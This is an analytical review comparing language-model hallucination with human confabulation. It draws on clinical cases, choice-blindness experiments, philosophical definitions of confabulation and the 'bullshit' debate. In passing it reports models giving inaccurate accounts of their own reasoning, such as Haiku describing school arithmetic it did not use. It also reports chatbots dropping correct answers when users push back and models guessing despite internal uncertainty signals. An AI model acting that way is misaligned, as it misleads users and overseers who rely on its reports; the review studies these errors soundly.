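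These figures also give a rough minimum for AUROC. If a score has only two levels, "answer" and "decline", its AUROC is the average of the share of right answers kept and the share of wrong answers removed. For GPT-5 this is (86% + 68%) / 2, or 0.77. That is well within Yona and colleagues' range, so a model with an ordinary AUROC can lose only a modest share of its right answers if the developer accepts a less ambitious target.

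The low hallucination rates of autumn 2026 are harder to interpret, because a model can lower its rate by declining to answer more often. Gemini 4 Argon answered 48% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly and 2% incorrectly, and left the other 50% unanswered or only partly answered. Whether this shows that the model is unusually good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones depends on how many of the remaining questions it would have got right if forced to answer.

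| Share of the remaining 50% that Argon would get right | Right answers withheld | Implied minimum AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0.93 |
| 30% | 24% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 34% | 0.79 |

The test doesn't force models to answer, so we don't know what share of the questions they declined they would have got right. When Kalai and colleagues made GPT-5-mini answer SimpleQA questions that it would otherwise have declined, it got only about 9% right. If Argon's share were similarly low, its discrimination would be well above the range that Yona and colleagues reported, and close to the level at which a model can avoid false answers while withholding few correct ones. But Argon is much more cautious than GPT-5-mini, so it probably withholds more correct answers.

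Even the first row of the table shows less than perfect discrimination, so Argon's results don't refute the strict form of the conjecture. But they cast doubt on whether 0.85 is a ceiling for the best models, since most of the published detectors were tested on older or much smaller ones. Google or an independent tester could settle the matter for Argon by requiring it to answer every question and counting how many it gets right among those it had previously declined.

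## What is confabulation in people?

*Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes Henry, a man with a poor memory after damage to the front of his brain. Henry knew that he was married and had four children. But when someone asked how long he had been married, he said four months, when it was actually 30 years. When asked how he could have four children after four months, he said they were adopted, although they were his biological children.

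In *Confabulation*, Moscovitch prints part of a 1987 interview with HW, a 61-year-old patient whose answers match Henry's so closely that they are almost certainly the same man. HW laughed when he mentioned the children and said, "Not bad for 4 months!" He gave the ages of two of his sons as 32 and 22, which was about right. The interviewer told him his records showed a marriage of over 30 years, but HW still said he had been married for four months. He then said this was his second marriage and he had divorced his first wife. When the interviewer suggested that divorce would be difficult for a Catholic, HW agreed and said the first marriage had been invalid.

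HW was confabulating, which means giving a false or ill-grounded account without intending to deceive. Moscovitch calls it "honest lying". HW's claim that he had been married for four months was a *primary* confabulation, a direct answer to a question. His claim that his children were adopted was *secondary*, because he made it to reconcile the first answer with what he knew about them.

### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

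Clinicians distinguish confabulations that a question or test provokes from those that patients produce spontaneously. In practice it is hard to be sure that nobody prompted a remark. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, therefore classed patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they at some point acted on what they said. A patient who announced a speech to parliament, for example, would count only if he did something about it, such as packing a suitcase. They measured provoked confabulation by counting the words that patients wrongly added when recalling a list.

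Six of the 16 patients with severe amnesia were spontaneous confabulators. One, a 58-year-old woman who had had a burst aneurysm, added no false words to the list. But one morning she packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse, explaining that she had to feed her little boy, though all her children were adults. A 42-year-old woman with a head injury added 37 false words, compared with an average of about one for healthy people, but never confabulated in conversation or acted on a false belief.

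Since each type can occur without the other, Schnider and colleagues concluded that they are different disorders rather than mild and severe degrees of the same one. Patients who did better on several measures of learning and fluency also tended to add more false words. Provoked confabulation may therefore be a side effect of searching hard through a damaged memory.

Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, later divided confabulations into four forms. Intrusions are false items in memory tests. Momentary confabulations, the form clinicians report most often, are false statements in conversation. Fantastic confabulations are completely implausible and rare. In behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, patients act on false ideas and are confused about the date, where they are and what they should be doing.

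### Korsakoff's syndrome and frontal damage

The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described patients of this last kind in the 19th century. Korsakoff's syndrome now means a severe loss of memory and the ability to learn, out of proportion to any other mental decline, caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1). The usual cause of the deficiency is years of heavy drinking.

*Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (Kopelman, 2023) describes C, a 61-year-old man who drank a bottle of whisky a day. C entered a London hospital in the early 2000s but gave the year as 1976 and his age as 42. After about ten weeks there, he said he had arrived two days earlier. He said he hadn't seen his brother for a long time because his brother had emigrated, but his brother visited every week. He also said he had worked as an aircraft technician the previous year, a job he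 had held 30 years earlier. C's IQ was 90, not far below his earlier IQ, which was estimated from his reading at 101.

Memory loss alone does not make people confabulate. Another of Kopelman's patients, a 47-year-old secretary, confabulated profusely when she entered hospital but stopped within a month, even though her memory did not recover. Three months later she had an IQ of 115 but scored below 50 on a memory scale where 100 is average.

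Damage to the lower, middle part of the frontal lobes seems to matter more. C's brain scan showed marked shrinkage at the front. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of brain damage studies, links confabulation especially to the rear of this lower, middle region. Many cases follow the rupture of an aneurysm in an artery that supplies it. According to Schnider, every reported patient who acted on confabulations after damage to a limited area had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eye sockets, or to areas directly connected with it. But only a minority of people with such damage develop lasting confusion, and almost all of those eventually recover, so the location of an injury is a poor predictor of who will confabulate.

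### Do patients fill gaps to avoid embarrassment?

One of the earliest explanations of confabulation is that patients make things up to cover their lapses. Schnider and colleagues tested this by asking questions that nobody could answer from memory, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a water-cove?", mixed with an equal number about real people, places and words. Confabulating patients showed no increased tendency to answer the fake questions.

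*A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* treats such results as disproof of the idea. It adds that confabulating patients do not invent answers to questions that almost anybody would answer with "I don't know", such as what they did on 13 March 1985. Kopelman's patient C is an exception. On a test that includes such questions, he said that Marilyn Monroe's father had been a chauffeur, and he also confabulated more than usual about unmemorable parts of his own life. Schnider accepts that gap-filling may explain some momentary confabulations, but not those that patients act on.

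Moscovitch likewise accepts that a wish to avoid embarrassment can explain secondary confabulations, such as HW's claim that his children were adopted. But it doesn't explain why HW first said that he had been married for four months. Most patients like him are also too indifferent to their condition to feel much embarrassment.

### Failed search and failed checking

Moscovitch traces confabulation to a failure of retrieval. The answers to some questions, such as where Paris is, come to mind almost automatically, but remembering when you were last in Paris takes a deliberate search. You have to work out what would help locate the memory, then check whether what comes to mind fits the question and everything else you know. In Moscovitch's view, patients confabulate when a faulty search or a damaged memory produces a wrong answer and they fail to reject it.

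To test this, Moscovitch gave patients single words and asked them to describe an event from their own lives for each one. Another version of the test asked for events from history. The cues are so vague that people have to search their memory for an answer. On the personal version, confabulating patients scored an average of 12.2 out of 36 without further prompting, compared with 24.7 for amnesic patients who didn't confabulate and 19.9 for healthy people. About half of the answers that the confabulating patients gave contained confabulations. In response to "assassination", one patient described a shooting contest between David and Goliath, involving Jesus, in which Goliath died by accident.

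Only four confabulating patients took part, so the averages are rough. But the answers about history show that patients can confabulate about more than their own lives. The one patient who couldn't produce any answers also confabulated least in daily life, which fits Moscovitch's view that patients must retrieve something in order to confabulate.

Partial knowledge may be especially likely to lead to confabulation. In informal tests, one patient correctly located familiar landmarks in Toronto and said he didn't know where unfamiliar ones were, but he confabulated about places he recognised and knew less well. HW could also recognise some of his limits. Despite strong suggestions that he could repair a typewriter or a camera, he correctly insisted that he couldn't, and said he could change a tyre.

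Schnider objects that patients who act on their confabulations do no worse on tests of planning and mental control than equally amnesic patients who don't confabulate. Moscovitch replies to similar findings that standard tests mostly detect damage to the sides of the frontal lobes and can miss damage lower down. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory harder to test.

### Memories that belong to another time

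Schnider instead asks why patients confuse the past with the present. One patient in Schnider's hospital, a retired psychiatrist, believed that she still worked there and kept leaving therapy sessions to see her patients. Her memories of such duties were real, but she couldn't tell that they no longer applied.

Schnider and colleagues developed a picture test to measure this confusion. In the first run, people see a long series of pictures and say which ones have already appeared. They can do this just by noticing whether a picture looks familiar. In the second run, they see the same set again and report only the pictures repeated within that run. Every picture is now familiar, so they have to sense whether they have already seen it in this run or only in the first.

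Healthy people find this easy, and amnesic patients who don't confabulate do about as well in the second run as in the first. Patients who act on their confabulations make many more false reports in the second run, even when they get a break of 30 to 60 minutes between runs and healthy people get only one minute. As individual patients improved on the test, they stopped confabulating and regained their sense of where they were.

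Schnider infers from these results that the orbitofrontal cortex normally marks memories that don't apply to the present, so that people don't act on them. Recordings of brain activity suggest that in healthy people this happens 200–300 milliseconds after a picture appears, before they have fully recognised it. A patient without this filter would experience an old memory as current and have no reason to doubt it.

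Schnider thinks the filter uses the same signal that an animal's brain produces when an expected reward doesn't arrive. In one experiment, amnesic patients had to predict which of two faces would have a mark on its nose. The confused patients learned the pattern as well as the others but were slower to give it up when it changed, much as the psychiatrist kept expecting patients who never came.

This is the best-tested of the three explanations, but Schnider claims it only for patients who are confused about reality. Most people who make false statements in conversation pass the picture test. The explanation may account for part of HW's story, since he had once been married for four months. An old memory seems less likely to have produced his claim that he adopted children in their twenties and thirties, which looks more like an attempt to repair a contradiction.

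### Reasons that people make up for their choices

Outside the clinic, psychologists study confabulation mainly by asking people to explain what they have just done, though the best-known early example involves a patient. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres that connect the two halves of the brain. The left half usually controls speech and processes what appears on the right side of a person's view, while the right half processes what appears on the left.

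Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux describe one such patient, P.S., in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They showed a chicken's claw to the left half of his brain and a snow scene to the right half, then asked him to point to matching pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. When they asked why, he said the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, had received no information about the snow, so he explained the shovel by what that half could see.

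In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported something similar in healthy shoppers. They asked 52 people to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, so about 25% of people should have chosen each, but about 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. People said they had chosen based on features such as the knit or the sheerness. Nobody mentioned the position, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

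Bortolotti points out that the same answer can come about in different ways, and imagines three shoppers who all say they chose the right-hand pair because it was the brightest. Sylvia thought it looked brightest and chose it for that reason, so her explanation is accurate, although her belief about the stockings is false. Roberto chose it because of its position and made up the reason afterwards, which is confabulation. Swati took the question as a request for a good reason to choose the pair, not for the cause of her choice. Bortolotti, like Nisbett and Wilson, thinks most of the shoppers were like Roberto. The experiment doesn't settle this, because nobody recorded what each person thought while choosing.

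Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) got around part of the problem in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers included those that people mentioned later.

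Many people then gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, but the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. The earrings can't have caused his choice, so this is clearer evidence than the stockings provide. People explained the swapped choices with about as much detail and certainty as their real ones. Like Swati, some may have just been saying what was attractive about the face in front of them, but they presented it as the reason for an earlier choice.

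### Claiming to know things that don't exist

Healthy people also claim knowledge that they can't have. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked 100 people to rate their general knowledge of personal finance and then their familiarity with 15 financial terms. Twelve of the terms were real, such as "home equity", and three were invented: "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit". People who rated their knowledge of finance higher claimed more familiarity with the invented terms.

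The link persisted in a later experiment with biological terms, even when the researchers warned people that some of the terms didn't exist. To test whether feeling knowledgeable causes overclaiming, they also gave people an easy geography quiz, a hard one or no quiz. Those who took the easy quiz felt they knew more about geography, and were then more likely to claim familiarity with places that don't exist.

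Overclaiming resembles confabulation because people appear sincere and don't recognise their own ignorance. But a rating of familiarity is a much smaller claim than a story about adopted children. "Fixed-rate deduction" also consists of real financial words, so some people may have recognised the words and wrongly concluded that they knew the term. The quiz experiment is more revealing because it shows that people judge whether they know something partly by how knowledgeable they feel in general.

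### Can a confabulation be true?

It seems that a confabulation can be true, although many medical definitions require it to be false. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (Bernecker, 2017) repeats the example of a patient who has lost all access to the facts of his life but happens to give the right number when a doctor asks his age. He produced this answer in the same way as his wrong ones, so it would be odd to call it a memory just because he was lucky.

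An explanation can also be ill-grounded when all its claims about the world are true. Bortolotti imagines Freya, who picks a nightgown because it is on the right but says she picked it because it is softer than the others. It is softer, so she is wrong only about why she chose it.

The philosopher William Hirstein therefore defines confabulation by the poor grounds for the claim. In Bernecker's version of the definition, people confabulate if they claim something, believe it and are confident of it, when the thought is ill-grounded and they don't know this but *should*. By "should", Hirstein means that they would realise it if their brains were working properly.

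This condition fits HW, but Bernecker argues that it is too strict for the shoppers who chose stockings. They had no way of knowing, by examining their own thoughts, that position had influenced them, so it makes little sense to say they should have known. Hirstein could reply that, because nothing in their brains had gone wrong, the shoppers were not confabulating. That reply would be consistent, but it would exclude the standard example of confabulation in healthy people. Bortolotti avoids the difficulty by requiring only that people don't know the main causes of their choice and give an ill-grounded account of them.

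Bernecker also argues that a genuine memory can be ill-grounded. Suppose Jill learned years ago that John F. Kennedy died in 1963. As a trick, her friends show her convincing evidence that he died in 1964, but she still believes the date she learned. Bernecker holds that she remembers the date, although she is no longer justified in believing it. The example is less damaging than it seems, because Jill once had good grounds, which her friends undermined, while HW never had any grounds for his adoption story.

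### A missing link or an unreliable process?

Bernecker's own definition covers only confabulations about the past and is based on where an apparent memory comes from. A genuine memory would be different if the past experience had been different. Confabulation lacks this dependence, either because there was no such experience or because the connection to it has been lost.

He illustrates this with a man called Kent, who has a car accident and then loses all memory of it in a second accident. A hypnotist later makes him believe that he was in an accident at a certain time and place, and by coincidence the description fits the first one. Kent's belief is true and he did experience the event, but he isn't remembering it. Bernecker would class this as a true confabulation.

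A subtler case involves Jane, whose depression makes her recall everyone she meets as unfriendly. She meets Jennifer, who really is unfriendly, and later recalls her that way. Her recollection is correct, and the meeting helped to cause it. But she would have recalled a friendly Jennifer in the same way, so Bernecker holds that she doesn't remember that Jennifer was unfriendly.

Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, rejects the need for such a link. In this view, remembering is a way of imagining the past, and everyone's memory fills in details that it didn't store. Remembering differs from confabulation because the process that constructs the memory is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce accurate results. When the process is unreliable, its results are confabulations, even the few that happen to be true. Michaelian's example is SD, a patient with a severe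 head injury who said that he had won a race the day before and received a piece of meat, which somebody put on his right knee. SD had been a runner and had once injured that knee, but his memory combined these facts in a way unlikely to match any real event.

The two definitions differ on whether some false memories count as confabulations. In a well-known type of experiment, researchers lead people to remember an event that never happened to them, such as getting lost in a shopping mall as a child. Such a memory is a confabulation by Bernecker's definition because it doesn't depend on a past experience. Michaelian excludes it because the person's memory system is working normally, and the person has only mistaken something they imagined for something that happened.

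Michaelian and Bernecker also disagree about accurate reconstructions. Suppose a woman with a good memory has kept no trace of one family dinner, but pictures it correctly from what such dinners were usually like. Michaelian can count this as remembering if the process is reliable enough. Bernecker can't, because the woman would picture the same dinner even if that evening had gone differently.

Both definitions are hard to apply at a patient's bedside. A doctor can't change what happened at HW's wedding to see whether his answers would change too, and can only estimate how reliable his memory would be in other circumstances. Bernecker suggests testing for dependence indirectly, by changing what people experience and seeing whether their memories change with it. This could work in a laboratory, but not for events that happened before a patient arrived.

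### What people gain by confabulating

Bortolotti acknowledges that confabulation has drawbacks. People who give an ill-grounded reason miss the real one, and they often acquire further false beliefs to support it. A shopper who says she chose the softest stockings believes that one of four identical pairs is softer than the rest. A manager who rejected a candidate out of unconscious prejudice may come to believe that the candidate lacked experience.

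But Bortolotti argues that confabulation can also help people, though they don't confabulate for that purpose. For someone with dementia or amnesia, an inaccurate story may preserve true information about the past, make sense of fragments that don't fit together and keep a conversation going. Laura, a woman with advanced dementia, says she spent the morning at the office when she was really in hospital. She retired long ago, but the story preserves something true about her earlier life. If she stopped talking about herself for fear of mistakes, she might lose contact with other people.

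Healthy people may benefit from seeing themselves as competent and consistent. Bortolotti cites research in which people with a strong sense of control over their lives persisted longer and solved problems better. In one study, graduates looking for jobs did better if they played down how much their preferences had changed. Giving a reason, even a wrong one, also lets other people question it. A listener who hears "I chose it because it's softer" can feel the fabric to check, whereas hearing "I just picked one" tends to end the discussion.

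This evidence is indirect because the studies measured confidence and a sense of consistency, not confabulation. People may also feel more in control because they are doing well, rather than the other way round. Bortolotti accepts that an honest "I don't know" can also invite discussion if listeners take it to mean that there is still an answer to find. It does less than confabulation to support people's sense that they act for good reasons. But most people who confabulate can't choose to say "I don't know", because they don't realise that they don't know.

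## Are model hallucinations the same kind of error as human confabulation?

Two errors can look alike, come from the same mechanism, or involve the same mental state. HW said he had been married for four months, and DeepSeek-V3 gave 3 July as Kalai's birthday. These errors look alike because both answers were specific, fluent and false, and neither was a lie. They would share a mechanism only if similar processes had failed in HW and in the model, and a mental state only if DeepSeek-V3 believed the date the way HW believed he had recently married.

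The evidence suggests that model hallucinations partly resemble human confabulations in their outward pattern. The mechanisms are similar only in very general terms, and nobody has shown that a hallucinating model is in the same mental state as a confabulating patient.

### The case for "confabulation"

Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that "hallucination" is the wrong word. In psychiatry it means a sensory experience with no outside stimulus, and a language model has no senses. They prefer "confabulation", which they describe as reconstructing something wrongly from existing knowledge, expectations and context without realising it. They think this term fits how a model fills in details from learned patterns and doesn't imply that the model is conscious.

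This is a good argument against "hallucination", but "confabulation" has a similar problem. Patients who confabulate believe what they say, so the word can suggest that a model has beliefs.

Smith and colleagues also compare a language model to the left half of the brain. They associate confabulation with damage to the right half, which leaves the more literal and overconfident left half in control, and they suggest that a person who checks the model's output fills the role of the right half. The split-brain patient P.S. fits this analogy, because the half of his brain that controlled speech invented a reason for the shovel. But the studies of memory patients link confabulation mainly to damage in the lower, middle part of the frontal lobes, so the analogy fits most of those patients poorly.

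De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, describe several parallels. People and models both produce plausible details when information is missing, and leading questions make both more likely to do so. Eyewitnesses may "remember" broken glass if someone asks how fast the cars were going when they *smashed* into each other. A model may likewise supply reasons if a user asks it to explain why vaccines cause autism. But De Boer and colleagues consider a model that repeats an error from its training text to be misinformed rather than confabulating.

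They see the similarity mainly in observable behaviour and call the underlying mechanisms "fundamentally different". They also describe both brains and models as systems that predict under uncertainty, but that description also fits correct answers and weather forecasts.

*The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV* (2026) makes a much stronger claim, that the parallel between hallucination and confabulation in Korsakoff's syndrome is "not metaphorical" but formal. It matches the two property by property, arguing that both systems work only forwards in time, produce convincing-sounding output, and cannot tell their fabrications from their legitimate output, so someone else has to check it.

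The last property is the most important, but it doesn't hold for models in general. Probes of a model's internal activity and repeated sampling of its output detect many false answers, though they miss others. The account of patients is also too simple. It attributes their confabulations to damage in the hippocampus, which is needed to form new memories, but many people with severe amnesia don't confabulate.

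### Do hallucinations read more like stories?

In *Confabulation: The Surprising Value of Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2024), Sui, Duede and colleagues looked for a measurable similarity between model hallucination and human confabulation. They define confabulation as an impulse to arrange the available information into a consistent story, even if that means inventing parts of it. They argue that because people use stories to make sense of events, hallucinated text may have some of the same value if it is more story-like than accurate text.

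Researchers trained a classifier on Reddit posts that experts had labelled as stories or not. They used the probability it assigned to "story" as a text's narrativity score, from 0 to 1. They then scored replies from three dialogue datasets in which other researchers had already identified hallucinations.

| Collection | Who wrote the hallucinated replies | Mean score, hallucinated | Mean score, truthful |
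|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | 0.638 |

Hallucinated replies scored as more story-like in all three collections, but the table is weak evidence about language models. People wrote the original FaithDial replies, so that result concerns human writing. In HaluEval, the only collection where a chatbot wrote all the hallucinated replies, the gap was 0.017, or about a tenth of the usual spread between replies. The cutoff score for the most story-like quarter of HaluEval replies was actually slightly higher for truthful replies than for hallucinated ones.

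Another weakness of the FaithDial comparison is that Sui and colleagues counted every reply without a hallucination label as truthful, including those labelled "generic" or "uncooperative". Such bland replies are unlikely to read like stories, whether or not they are accurate.

They also found that more story-like replies were more coherent. With more than 65,000 replies, the link was statistically clear but tiny, with narrativity accounting for well under 1% of the variation in coherence by their measure of fit. They acknowledge that they haven't tested whether people benefit from story-like false answers. Such an answer seems unlikely to help someone who asks for a birthday or a drug's target.

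### The case against borrowing words from psychology

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "hallucinate", "confabulate" and "bullshit" even as metaphors. In the theory they use, a metaphor helps people understand one thing by mapping it onto another that they understand better. It can fail because the two things are too different, because it is unclear which parts correspond, or because the second thing is itself unclear. "Life is hell" fails for the last reason, since people know more about life than about hell.

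Pantsar and Fabry argue that "confabulation" is unclear because researchers use it for memory disorders, denial of illness, and healthy people's explanations of their choices. Narrowing it to false memories would make it clearer, but the term would then not fit chatbots, because it would mean seeming to remember an event from one's own past, and a chatbot has no personal past to remember. Human confabulation also helps people make sense of their lives, and they see no evidence that a chatbot's errors serve any such purpose.

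These are strong reasons to deny that the two errors are literally the same. They are weaker objections to a metaphor, because every metaphor compares things that differ in important ways. Pantsar and Fabry themselves give "the mind is a machine" as an example of a metaphor that can work, although minds and steam engines are very different. Writers can also remove most of the ambiguity by saying which sense of "confabulation" they mean.

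Pantsar and Fabry are more persuasive about the practical risk that some readers will take the words literally and conclude that chatbots have perceptions, beliefs or intentions. They suggest plain terms such as "inaccurate" or "factually incorrect" instead. Those terms avoid that risk, but they don't separate a guess from a learned misconception or a slip in arithmetic, which need different remedies. The term "arbitrary error" makes one of these distinctions without borrowing from psychology.

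In *Humans versus Machines*, Marcus argues that a language model's errors come from "a different underlying process" than human errors do. People say false things because they lie, misremember, don't think, take drugs or have a mental disorder. A language model, he argues, reconstructs likely words, and it produces true and false statements in the same way.

Marcus is right that a model doesn't need a special process to produce a false answer, but this doesn't separate models from people as sharply as he suggests. In Michaelian's account of memory, people also reconstruct the past by a single process that is usually but not always accurate.

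Marcus also writes that models can't tell truth from falsehood and never check facts, which is too strong for current systems. DeepSeek-R1 counts letters correctly by spelling out the word, and Kalai and colleagues removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers by having it answer twice and compare the answers. Both methods catch errors before a user sees them, though neither gives a model reliable knowledge of what is true.

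### Filling a gap

The most common argument for the term "confabulation" is that both patients and models fill gaps. Pantsar and Fabry quote the technology journalist Benj Edwards, who prefers the word because "there's a creative gap-filling principle at work". But the comparison is weakest for answers about things that don't exist. The confabulating patients whom Schnider and colleagues tested were no more likely than usual to answer questions about invented people and things, whereas small language models explained the invented terms in PhantomBench about a third of the time.

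The two errors are more alike when knowledge is partial. One of Moscovitch's patients confabulated only about Toronto landmarks that he half knew, and Claude 3.5 Haiku invented an answer about the well-known Andrej Karpathy but not about the lesser-known Josh Batson. In both cases, recognising a name seems to have encouraged an answer without the knowledge to support it. The comparison rests on informal tests of one patient and a few prompts to one model, so it is a promising hypothesis at most. Healthy people make a similar error when they feel knowledgeable about a subject and claim to know terms that don't exist.

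How much the gap matters also depends on the theory of human confabulation. Kim and colleagues hypothesise that a model makes the persistent errors they call confabulations because the relevant memory is absent or inaccessible, whereas in a semantic illusion the model has the information. Yet Moscovitch and Schnider both describe patients who may still have the relevant memories but search for them badly, fail to check them, or apply them to the wrong time. These patients' errors may be closer to semantic illusions than to what Kim and colleagues call confabulations.

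### Sincerity and belief

People who confabulate don't intend to deceive. Neither does a model that guesses a birthday, but the same is true of a stopped clock, which has no intentions at all. Human sincerity also requires the speaker to believe what they say.

Schnider looked for evidence of belief in patients' actions, such as packing a suitcase to leave the hospital. Researchers can look for comparable evidence in a model without settling whether it is conscious. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, applies terms such as "grounded" to a model's output according to how it functions and makes no claim about inner experience. On that approach, a model would hold something like a belief if it gave the same answer when the question was repeated and when it was reworded, and relied on that answer when responding to other questions.

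DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays fail this test, whereas HW held to his four months when the interviewer contradicted him. A misconception that a model repeats every time passes more easily, but de Boer and colleagues would call that model misinformed. The best candidates are errors based on a misleading association, such as saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. A model can keep making such an error even if its training text never stated it. Even then, a stable answer shows only that the model is consistently disposed to give it, which many philosophers wouldn't accept as belief.

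### Memory, checking and correction

Patients with memory disorders confabulate about lives they have lived. The retired psychiatrist in Schnider's hospital, for example, kept leaving to see her patients. Chatbots make a similar-looking mistake when they present an old policy as current, but the causes can be quite different. The psychiatrist's brain failed to suppress an old memory, whereas a model may have no later information because its training ended before the policy changed.

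The comparison is stronger for checking, the step that fails in Moscovitch's theory. De Boer and colleagues describe an "editor" that checks whether a memory fits the question and everything else the person knows. They say models have no such monitoring of their own, apart from some rudimentary abilities in advanced ones. But experiments on models' internal activity suggest that they have something that partly serves this function, since features in Haiku can block an answer and a familiar name can switch those features off.

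This makes the two errors more alike than de Boer and colleagues allow, but only broadly. A patient has lost a check that used to work, and usually regains it if the brain recovers, whereas a model has no earlier healthy state. Developers train it to decline to answer, and that training may be incomplete or may reward guessing. The features in Haiku also seem to respond to whether a name is familiar, while the check Moscovitch describes in people compares a particular memory with other knowledge.

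People and models also tend to respond differently to correction. When corrected, HW defended his false claim by adding a second marriage to his story. Pantsar and Fabry note that ChatGPT often apologises when a user points out a mistake. But chatbots can also abandon correct answers when users challenge them, so an apology isn't evidence that the model has found its error.

### What the definitions of confabulation imply

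Philosophers who define human confabulation disagree about what makes an account ill-grounded, and their definitions differ on whether a model's output counts as confabulation. The table applies them to a wrong birthday, a guessed birthday that happens to be right, and the claim that Obama was born in Chicago.

| Definition | Wrong guess | Lucky guess | Obama and Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common medical definition: a false memory, with no intent to deceive | Yes, if stored facts count as memories | No | Yes, if stored facts count as memories |
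| Hirstein: a confident, ill-grounded belief that a properly working brain would reject | Only if the model has beliefs | Only if the model has beliefs | Only if the model has beliefs |
| Bernecker: an apparent memory that doesn't depend on the relevant past experience | Yes, if training counts as experience | Yes, if training counts as experience | Probably, if training counts as experience |
| Michaelian: the product of an unreliable memory process | Yes, if recalling a fact counts as remembering | Yes, if recalling a fact counts as remembering | Unclear |
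| Bortolotti: an ill-grounded explanation of one's own choice | No | No | No |

Hirstein's definition is the hardest for a model to meet, even if we grant that it has beliefs, because there is no obvious standard for whether a model is working properly. If the standard is the developer's aims, a base model that invents a birthday is working properly, because it is doing exactly what pretraining shaped it to do.

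Bernecker's definition is easier to apply to models than to patients, because nobody can change a patient's past. With small models, at least, researchers can change the training text, retrain the model and ask the same question again. If the model gives the same birthplace for Obama however they change the text about his birth, its answer doesn't depend on the relevant information. But training on text may not be enough like experience for the definition to apply at all.

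Under Michaelian's definition, whether the Chicago answer about Obama's birthplace is a confabulation depends on how broadly one describes the process that produced it. People often have strong links with the city where they were born, so answering from such a link may be fairly reliable overall, and the Chicago answer would then be an ordinary error of memory. If the process is described more narrowly, as "answering from association when the birthplace is somewhere else", it is never right, and the answer would be a confabulation. The same difficulty arises with people, but it is worse for models because there is no agreed way to divide their computation into processes.

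Each of the first four definitions clearly covers model hallucinations only if we make an assumption about memory, experience or belief. Whether models confabulate therefore depends partly on how broadly we use those words, and further experiments on models can't settle the question alone.

### Are models indifferent to the truth?

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater reject both "hallucination" and "confabulation" and call ChatGPT's output "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt's bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true, unlike a liar, who cares about the truth and tries to hide it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish "hard" bullshit, which is also meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which involves no such intention. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

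This account explains why a model's true and false answers can sound the same, without assuming that the model has memories or beliefs. It also gives readers a reason not to trust an answer just because it sounds informed.

Pantsar and Fabry reply that even soft bullshit requires a speaker with an agenda. They object that the argument for hard bullshit infers that ChatGPT has intentions from the fact that people can describe it as having them. Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, argues that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive, and that the concept of bullshit loses its moral force without one. An actor rehearsing a script doesn't care whether the lines are true either, but isn't bullshitting.

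Routledge also denies that the way models work is indifferent to truth. A compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field, yet it helps people find north. Similarly, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" makes the sentence true. He objects that calling all output bullshit is too indiscriminate. Wyatt, in *Output first*, proposes applying the term according to the quality of a model's output instead of Frankfurt's account, which would at least separate a correct answer about Shakespeare from an invented reference.

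Whether a model's internal signals of ignorance rebut the charge that it is indifferent to truth depends on what "indifferent" means. If it means that the model doesn't care about the truth, the signals are irrelevant, just as a smoke alarm's response to smoke doesn't show that it cares about fires. If it means that a model is as likely to answer when it would be wrong as when it would be right, the charge is false for many models. GPT-5-mini, for example, mainly declined the SimpleQA questions that it was likely to get wrong.

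The connection is indirect and sometimes fails, as it did when Haiku answered the question about Karpathy. A model can also have a usable signal and guess anyway, as the smaller models in Nguyen and colleagues' study sometimes did. Such a case is in one way closer to bullshit than to confabulation, because a student bluffing through a seminar has some idea that they haven't done the reading, while a patient like HW has no idea that his answer is wrong. Internal signals therefore weaken both the general claim that models are indifferent to truth and the comparison with patients who don't realize they lack the answer.

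Training also changes how closely a model's answers follow these signals. In the KARL experiments, "indifferent to truth" describes the models better after training that graded answers as right or wrong than after training that rewarded declining to answer, so indifference can't be a fixed property of all language models.

### False accounts of their own reasoning

The closest parallel with human confabulation comes from models explaining how they reached an answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum at about 92. Another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

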